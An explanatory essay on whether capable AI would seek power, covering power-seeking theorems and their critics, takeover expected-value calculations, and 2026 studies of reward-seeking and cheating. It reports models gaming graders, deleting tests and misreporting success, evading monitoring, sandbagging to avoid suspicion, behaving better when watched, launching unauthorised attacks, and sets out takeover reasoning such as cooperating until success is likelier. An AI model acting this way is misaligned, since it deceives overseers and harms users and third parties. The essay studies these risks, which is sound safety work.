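The shutdown state offers no choice, so its POWER is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. At the junction the agent can take the highest of three random numbers. The highest of *n* averages n/(n + 1), so the junction's POWER is 3/4. For a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, only the final state matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is the best choice in one case in four.

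A less patient agent also cares about the reward at the junction. In this example, the chance that shutdown is best is 1/2 − γ/4. It falls from 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step to 1/4 for a fully patient one.

The general theorem doesn't require uniform or independent rewards. Suppose the possible futures from one state include a copy of all the possible futures from another, after relabelling the states. Turner and colleagues proved that the state with more options then has at least as much POWER for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that, among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's numbers to the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other.

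They also proved that agents which maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular end state if they can reach others. Programmers often represent shutdown as a state with no way out, so for most reward functions such an agent does best to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen and rules out thousands of other outcomes that the player could have reached by staying alive.

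This result is easy to overstate, because it applies to every single end state. In the example, the agent is no more likely to choose any particular exit than to choose shutdown. It usually avoids shutdown because choosing it means giving up three alternatives. Moving to the position with the most POWER is also not always the best choice. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between a position that can reach three end states, with a POWER of 3/4, and one that can reach only two of the same three, with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the more powerful position is the best choice only one time in three, because it is a detour unless the third end state is the best.

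Another difficulty is that POWER assumes perfect knowledge. By this measure, anybody choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, since one of the available tickets is the winning one. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version for agents with limited knowledge. In their example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that knows nothing about where its actions lead has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. If it learns how to reach three end states, it can get the best of three rewards, and its power rises to 3/4. If it learns how to reach all five, its power rises to 5/6, although nothing outside the agent has changed.

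Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world or act optimally, and designers usually try to choose good rewards rather than random ones.

### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he thinks it gives little support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity.

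Tarsney first objects that the theorems address the wrong premise. A system's resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop it if it is already trying to take over, but not why it would try. The conjecture about resources would fill this gap, but Turner and colleagues give little argument for it. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an AI that wanted to save the whales would want more POWER too. Tarsney also shows how several people can all have complete power at once. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, any one of them could get any pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want incompatible things and won't give way, and the theorem doesn't include such a conflict.

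His next objection is that developers could easily remove the danger, if it were what the theorem describes. Replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state in Dreamland is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. In the small example above, suppose Dreamland has *k* states with random rewards. A patient agent enters it whenever the best of the *k* + 3 states is a dream, which happens in k/(k + 3) of cases:

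| States in Dreamland | Chance that a patient agent enters |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 97 | 97% |

If this result is right, building Dreamland and telling AI systems about it would be a simple solution. One could object that a clever agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will prefer, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on counting states.

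A defender of the argument can still justify treating dreams and the outside world differently, because the goals that people worry about are mostly about the outside world. For an AI that wants more paperclips, all dreams are equally useless, but a world full of paperclips is very different from a world without them. Dreamland and shutdown then each count as one option, while the outside world offers many. The conclusion still holds, but it now depends on the assumption that AI systems care mainly about the outside world. That might not be true of a system that cared mainly about its own conduct, or about carrying out the last instruction it received.

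Thorstad's last objection is that agents act on the values they have, so what they would do with those values swapped around is little evidence of how they will behave. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and gives the outcomes values of 1 and −100. If somebody swapped the numbers, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are also options, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime. But this doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because he could not easily have ended up with the rearranged values.

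The number of options matters more when their values vary independently. Suppose that training reliably gives shutdown a reward of 0.9 and leaves the rewards of the three other end states random. Shutdown is then best with probability 0.9³, or 73%, compared with 25% if all four rewards were random. With 30 other end states, the probability falls to 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, because at least one of the 30 will very probably score above 0.9. The real world offers far more than 30 options, which would favour the theorems if each option got its own random reward, as this calculation assumes. But an agent that had learned to avoid harming people would give low values to all the harmful options together, so adding another thousand of them would make no difference.

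### Imperfect agents and trained agents

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), addresses some of these points by dropping the assumption that agents act optimally. Its results require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings (such as its reward function) can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

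Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. Suppose the outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits the best. In general, if every setting that leads to death has *n* counterparts that lead to survival, and no two of these settings share a counterpart, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The agent doesn't need to be clever. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also counts as retargetable, but one that always picks death, whatever its settings, does not.

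Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable learning methods will be more retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning method called DQN explored so badly that it never left the first room, so no choice of reward could send it anywhere else. Suppose a better method can also find a sword a few rooms away. If the agent stays near the start because a key there is worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli think the agents of 2022 were safe for a similar reason, because those agents could not learn the complicated series of actions needed to resist their designers. Some recent models can break into hardened networks without help, which suggests that this limit is weakening.

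Turner and Tadepalli's work addresses the objection that real agents are imperfect, but it does little to answer Thorstad's point about swapped values. If developers could have trained an agent to do something quite different, their method is flexible, but we still don't know how likely they were to do so. Turner and Tadepalli say the results should not cause concern about an AI that shares human interests, or about one that can be retargeted only in its immediate actions and not in the outcomes it brings about.

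Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to a full reply because they consider only goals that fit the agent's training. They assume that the agent has learned one reward function at random from all those for which its behaviour in training was the best possible. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training.

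The proof again relies on a swap. In this model, the shutdown state gives its reward once, while an agent that carries on can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If shutdown is still the best choice, its reward must be higher than the reward for any of those other states. Swapping its reward with one of theirs makes carrying on better. The swapped goal still fits the agent's training, because the agent never visited either state in training. If the agent can usefully return to *n* states, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown.

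An impatient agent has far fewer reasons to stay on than a patient one, because a state counts towards *n* only if the discounted rewards from it add up to more than a single immediate reward of the same size. If the agent needs *k* steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the condition is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ) > 1. With γ = 0.5, only states one step away meet it. With γ = 0.9, states up to 22 steps away do, and with γ = 0.99, states up to 459 steps away do.

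This result's weakness is its assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope others will relax. For example, they assume that rewards are never negative, but an agent that received a small penalty for every step might prefer to stop. More importantly, they assume that the new situation shares no states with training, and that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those consistent with training. Together these assumptions mean that nothing the agent learned in training affects how it values the new states. Real systems generalise from their training, sometimes well and sometimes badly. The theorem is a good argument against relying on training that never dealt with shutdown or anything like it, but it doesn't give the probability that a system whose training covered such situations will avoid shutdown.

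### Agents with random goals

Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires that are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. In any single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, she is slightly more likely to choose one whose results are predictable. This is because she values an act with many possible results at their average, which is usually middling, while the value of a predictable act can be very high or very low. In one of his examples, her chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

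Gallow also proves that Sia will choose any given act with a probability of at least 1 in 2^(n−1), where *n* is the number of acts available. If seizing power were one of four options, she would choose it with a probability of at least one in eight. But real agents have far more than four options, and with 20 the guaranteed minimum is only about one in 500,000.

He does find two tendencies that resemble Bostrom's. In a simple case where Sia can keep her desires or change them, and will later choose between two prizes, she keeps them about two times in three. If she keeps them, she gets the better prize, and if she changes them, she gets whichever one her new desires select. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges this finding, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

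The other tendency is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize on any one of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If we compare any two of her ten possible plans, either is equally likely to be the better one. But nine of the ten begin with waiting, so she will probably wait on the first day. The same reasoning limits what Gallow's result about pairs of acts can show. Even if either of any two complete plans is equally likely to be better, most of the good plans may still begin in the same way, for example by acquiring resources.

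Gallow doesn't accept that a preference for more choices is a preference for survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play. The example works because the safe option leaves her nothing more to decide. This is unusual, because agents that stay alive normally have more to decide than agents that don't. Gallow's doubts about human extinction are harder to dismiss. A world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions an agent faces.

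Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and finds more truth in Bostrom's thesis. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different final outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends that range in every direction, almost any such agent will choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get it. This explains why survival is usually worth having, since a living agent can still do nothing if that is best. Free information is similarly useful because the agent can always ignore it.

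Most real choices increase an agent's power in some ways and reduce it in others, so which option is better depends on the agent's goal. Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. There are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving the rest equally likely, or make any one of them three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the chance of a satisfactory outcome for two kinds of agent.

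| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are good, one is bad) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good, nine are bad) | 11% | 25% |

Neither option gives more power for every purpose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

Absolute power is an exception, because no position could be better for any goal than one from which an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that most agents with a good chance of getting such power will be tempted to seek it, unless they can already expect a very desirable result without it or seeking it has very serious downsides. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, its general usefulness is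 much weaker evidence of what an AI will do.

### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad's main objection is that none of this shows how far an agent would go. The argument for disaster needs what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want some power, as Thorstad wants his monthly salary, but hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

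He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. An agent might care far too little about people losing control, or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh any concern for them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since states also hold back because their rivals can fight back.

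A simple calculation shows what these disagreements depend on. Let an agent choose between cooperating with people and trying to take over. Give a successful takeover a value of 1, a failed one 0, and cooperation a value *b* somewhere in between. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Takeover therefore pays only when *p* is greater than *b*.

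The value of *b* depends on the goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might get a factory by cooperating and most of the matter in the solar system by taking over, so its *b* is tiny. If *b* is one in a million, any chance of success above one in a million is enough to justify an attempt. Gallow's milk-delivering AI can get almost everything it wants by going to the shop. If its *b* is 0.99, it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99% sure of success, and even then it gains almost nothing.

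The agent may have other values as well. Suppose that it dislikes harming people, and that an attempted takeover costs it *c* on the same scale whether or not it succeeds. It may also be impatient. If cooperation pays at once but success pays only after *T* years, the agent discounts success by γ^T. Takeover then pays when

p > (b + c) / γ^T

The table gives the chance of success an agent would need for each of three goals. The harm is 0.05, and the delay is ten years with γ = 0.9 a year.

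| Goal | Basic case | With a cost for harm | With a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended (b = 0.000001) | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.0003% |
| In between (b = 0.3) | 30% | 35% | 86% |
| Easily satisfied (b = 0.99) | 99% | never | never |

Moderate impatience makes little difference to an agent with an open-ended goal. A dislike of causing harm seems to help much more, but 0.05 is a very large number on this scale. It means the agent cares about the harm one-twentieth as much as it cares about everything it could gain by controlling the world, which is 50,000 times as much as it cares about everything it could gain by cooperating. If it cared only ten times as much about the harm as about the gains from cooperation, it would still attempt a takeover that had an 11 in a million chance of success. An open-ended goal can therefore outweigh a concern for people that would look quite strong in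 ordinary circumstances.

An easily satisfied goal isn't completely safe either. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, gives the example of a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. Such a system might take control to make sure that nobody could release the button. If cooperation gave it a 99% chance of keeping the button pressed, and takeover a 99.9% chance, it would do slightly better by taking over. But the gain is only 0.009, so a slight dislike of harming people, worth 0.01 on the same scale, would be enough to stop it. An easily satisfied goal therefore helps mainly because the agent's other values don't have to be as good to prevent a takeover.

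Attitudes to risk also affect whether a takeover is worth attempting. Suppose an agent would control 1% of the world's resources if it cooperated and all of them if it took over. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, *b* is 0.01. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, so that each extra unit is worth less to the agent than the last, *b* rises to 0.1, and the agent needs ten times as high a chance of success before a takeover is worth attempting.

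This also helps answer Thorstad's claim that agents might seek only moderate power. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of gaining 1% of the world's resources by fairly ordinary means, and a 5% chance of gaining all of them by a takeover. If value is proportional to resources, the moderate plan is worth 0.0095 and the takeover 0.05, so the agent does better to attempt the takeover. If value follows the square-root rule instead, the moderate plan is worth 0.095, nearly twice as much as the takeover. People are usually closer to the square-root rule, since a second million pounds matters less to them than the first. Their moderation is therefore weak evidence about a system whose goal can never be fully satisfied.

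*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) therefore concentrates on AI systems with "broadly-scoped" misaligned goals, which extend over long periods and large scales, and argues that training will probably produce them. If it does, and if such systems care little about people, Thorstad's objection is much weaker. But neither the calculation nor the power-seeking theorems show that AI systems will have open-ended goals, or only one goal, so his criticism of the general argument stands. The usefulness of power doesn't by itself explain why an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity, and a convincing argument must also address what the agent wants and how much else it cares about.

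The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. An agent with a 5% chance of success today might expect a 60% chance in two years. If *b* is 0.3, it should cooperate for now and try to take over later. An agent with an easily satisfied goal would keep cooperating even then, so the two agents could behave identically for the first two years.

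## How goals come out differently from what was intended

Whether a capable AI system would seek power depends on its goals, which developers can't simply choose. They try to turn their intentions into the system's behaviour through several steps, and something can go wrong at each.

Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs faulty software. It can't reward "good repairs" directly, so it rewards code that passes a set of tests. If the tests miss some faults, the reward already differs from what the company wants. Training then strengthens whatever the agent did before it got a high score, which might be a careful repair or the deletion of a test that kept failing. Even if every high score came from an honest repair, the agent could have learned to make software work, to make tests pass, or to please whoever scores its work. These goals lead to the same behaviour in training but to different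 behaviour in a new situation, such as when a customer hands over a program that has no tests.

Instructions have gaps too. A customer who asks an agent to speed up a program assumes, without saying so, that it won't delete the customer records to do it. Developers write constitutions, which set out general principles, partly to fill such gaps, but a model still has to learn to act on those principles.

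### Rewards that leave something out

In a 2019 book that Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an extreme example of reward misspecification. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds. The instruction was to cure cancer quickly, and it left out everything else people care about.

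Real cases are much less dramatic. In one that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded a simple simulated agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, a system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the red brick's height, so it turned the brick on its end instead.

Russell's system does look for a cure, and the harm comes from what the instruction left out. The tomato agent doesn't achieve even the stated aim, because it fools the measurement instead. Fooling the measurement like this is called reward hacking, and language models do it too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to mark one's own work. Language models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes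 without being told to.

### What choosing by a proxy costs

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people really want. Even a fairly good proxy becomes less reliable when someone uses it to pick the best of many candidates. Let

proxy score = true value + error

where true value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning candidate scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

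True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is true value. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error in its favour. Someone who could see true value directly would have picked a candidate worth about 3.2.

This is disappointing but not dangerous. The winner is still far better than a candidate picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average, and a larger search finds a better winner. A noisier proxy is less useful. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, for example, the winner scores about 10 but is worth only about 1.

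The result can be much worse if the error has heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the marking that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its true value. The table gives the winner's average true value with and without this flaw.

| Number of candidates | Normal error only | With the rare flaw |
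|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A group of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one that exploits the flaw, and a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A candidate that exploits the flaw always beats those that don't, so on average the larger search produces a much higher score but a worse result. With 10,000 candidates, about ten exploit the flaw, and the choice between them again depends partly on merit. But if there are ever larger flaws at ever lower frequencies, a bigger search keeps finding a bigger flaw. As long as true value has no such tail, the winner's average true value then falls towards 0, and the search achieves less and less.

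Training also searches a huge number of possible behaviours, and a more capable model can find flaws in the reward that a weaker one would miss, so a flawed reward doesn't automatically become less of a problem as AI improves. Still, in this statistical model, the highest-scoring candidate is at worst no better than a random one. A disaster like the one Russell describes also requires the high-scoring behaviour to be harmful, and the statistics don't show that it will be.

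### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward matches the intended one. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved around a maze with keys and locked chests. It received a reward only for opening chests, which was what the researchers wanted it to do, and it needed a key for each one. When the researchers later put it in mazes with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

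The reason is that keys were scarce in training. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. An agent that cares only about chests will collect all three keys and open three chests, and so will an agent that also likes keys for their own sake. Both get the same reward, so the training algorithm doesn't favour either. In a maze with six keys and three chests, the agent that cares only about chests stops after three keys, while the other goes after all six.

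Similar mistakes have turned up elsewhere. In one game the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

Developers can fix such mistakes by varying the training, such as by moving the coin or adding spare keys. Thorstad expects this to happen anyway as systems become more capable and encounter a wider range of situations. He thinks a model trained on text about almost every area of human knowledge is unlikely to confuse keys with chests, and he is probably right. But more variety corrects a wrong goal only if some training situation reveals it. Every training situation includes a grader, the process that scores the model's output. A model whose goal is to satisfy the grader will score at least as well in every situation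 as a model with the goal the developers intended, provided it can work out what the grader rewards.

### Models that side with the grader

Researchers call this goal reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. A team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research measured it by looking at how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

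If the prompt describes the grader's preferences, a model may suspect a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. So they changed the models' beliefs through training. They wrote fake research papers, news articles and textbooks that presented certain claims as fact, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions.

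In one pair, for example, the documents for one copy stated that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy stated the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (share of compact loops when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (share of compact loops when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

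If the shares were 70% and 20%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative for a model that sided with users and zero for one that ignored both. The comparison is necessary because merely mentioning compact loops in documents might make any model use them more often.

The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged across 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. So the training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

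They also tested honesty, using an experiment in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish its task without it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 runs.

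| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. The same pattern of incentives also determined what it did in a second test, where it had to choose between falsifying a regulatory report and suffering bad consequences.

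The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that a model Redwood thought had a weaker cheating habit changed far less. The method also correctly identified which party each of three other models had learned to please.

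These are strong results about o3, but they may not apply to every model. In December 2026, an independent researcher, vigji, tried to reproduce them in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on the kind of model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides some evidence that the kind of model matters. It reports that models in the GPT-OSS family readily extended cheating to new coding exploits, while Qwen 3 models improved significantly at this only when researchers explicitly asked them to cheat.

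### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training corrects narrow mistakes such as hoarding keys, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. With ten kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000 attempts, which may be enough for the model to learn a trick that works only on that kind. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only ten. In both cases, the model can use all 10,000 attempts to practise a strategy that works on every task, such as finding out what the grader rewards.

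*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency raises the variety needed by roughly the same percentage.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework, described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. They aim to measure these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

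Doing what the developers meant is also a strategy that works in many environments, so variety alone needn't favour reward-seeking over good behaviour. The difference comes from tasks on which the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader and the developers agree on 98% of tasks. A model that follows the developers' intentions then earns 0.98 per task on average, while one that always satisfies the grader earns 1. Imagine, crudely, that each round of training makes a strategy more or less common in proportion to what it earns. After 500 rounds, the odds in favour of reward-seeking have grown by

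(1 / 0.98)^500 ≈ 24,000

A strategy that started with a share of one in 10,000 would now have about 70%. With a perfect grader, the ratio would be 1 and reward-seeking would not spread, but nothing would remove it either. Real models make mistakes about what their graders will reward, which would slow the growth. Still, the calculation suggests that small errors in grading matter more when training is longer.

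### How often current models cheat

Cheating is easier to observe than reward-seeking, and several groups now measure it. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

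| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the differences between the best models are uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

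These rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tie on Gray Swan's scenarios, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. peralice at first took some of Fable's cheating for grading errors, but a closer look showed that Fable had given false descriptions of its own solutions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A high score on such an evaluation may therefore reflect a shortcut rather than the ability being tested.

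People and AI judges both miss some cheats, which is another source of error. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting exploits in realistic programming tasks, so that a program can check whether the model used one.

Outside tests, severe cases seem to be fairly rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions at Transluce, a research organisation. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. A 2% rate would still mean 20,000 severe cases in a million sessions.

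An agent's tendency to cheat can also change without new training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. So a low cheating rate among agents working alone may be a poor guide to how they will behave in a team.

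### Understanding an intention and acting on it

Thorstad argues that stories like Russell's assume a machine with a very primitive understanding of instructions. They made sense when people expected to program goals into AI by hand, but language models capture a great deal of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that this understanding makes language models much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

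This is a good answer to the fear that an AI will misread a crude instruction. But a system can understand exactly what people want without caring about it, just as a swindler can understand his victims. We can't tell from GPT-4o's refusal whether it cared about people or only wanted a good mark for its answer, since either motive would lead it to refuse to infect them.

Some of the evidence on cheating is hard to explain as misunderstanding. Zhang found agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This reasoning implies that the model had a fairly good idea of what its overseers wanted.

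Gray Swan's results support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.8 Flash could surely explain why an agent shouldn't delete another team's files, so a lack of understanding probably doesn't account for the difference between 62.8% and 0.8%. But the figures also partly support Thorstad, because they show that developers can produce a capable model that hardly ever cheats on these tasks. If training inevitably produced wrong goals, the rates probably wouldn't vary so much. The low rates could also mean that some models have learned which situations look like tests.

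To find out whether a model cheats because it misunderstands the task or because it is aiming for a high score, researchers would need to vary what it knows about people's intentions separately from what it believes about its reward. If the model misunderstands, a clear explanation of the task should stop the cheating. If it understands but is aiming for a high score, an explanation should make little difference, while changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour a lot. A model that really cares about what people want should behave well even when it believes that the grader rewards something else and nobody is watching.

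Efroni's benchmark tests part of this by varying how much the prompt reveals about the planted exploit. If a model avoids only the exploit mentioned in the prompt, it is following a rule, but if it also avoids exploits the prompt doesn't mention, it is more likely to be following the purpose of the task.

The experiment with o3 comes closer to a full test, and its late snapshot mostly followed the grader. But safety training might have changed that, and models with such training are harder to interpret. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line gave no new information about the task, so Fable 5.2 may behave better when it knows someone is measuring its behaviour. It may also have taken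 the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. As peralice stresses, the work took only a couple of days and is very tentative.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps here but isn't enough. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, and that its reasoning often doesn't match what it does next. Penalizing bad reasoning could make this worse by teaching the model to leave that reasoning out of what it writes.

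### From cheating to control

A model can cheat without having power as a goal. It may not even be aiming for a high score, since cheating can be a habit. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. A model that does aim for a high score may do so only on its current task. It can often reach the maximum score within hours and with little effort, so a takeover that took years would not serve its goal.

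Even so, a model can do serious damage in pursuit of a score. Faisal reports that in the OpenAI test that got out of control in July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. AISI later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would overstep in a similar way. The institute ran these tests in simulations to prevent real harm, and switched off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the model, told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, carried out a range of unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. These are examples of systems gaining access they shouldn't have because it would help with their task. They fit the idea of instrumental convergence on a small scale, but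 they don't show that the systems wanted to keep the access afterwards.

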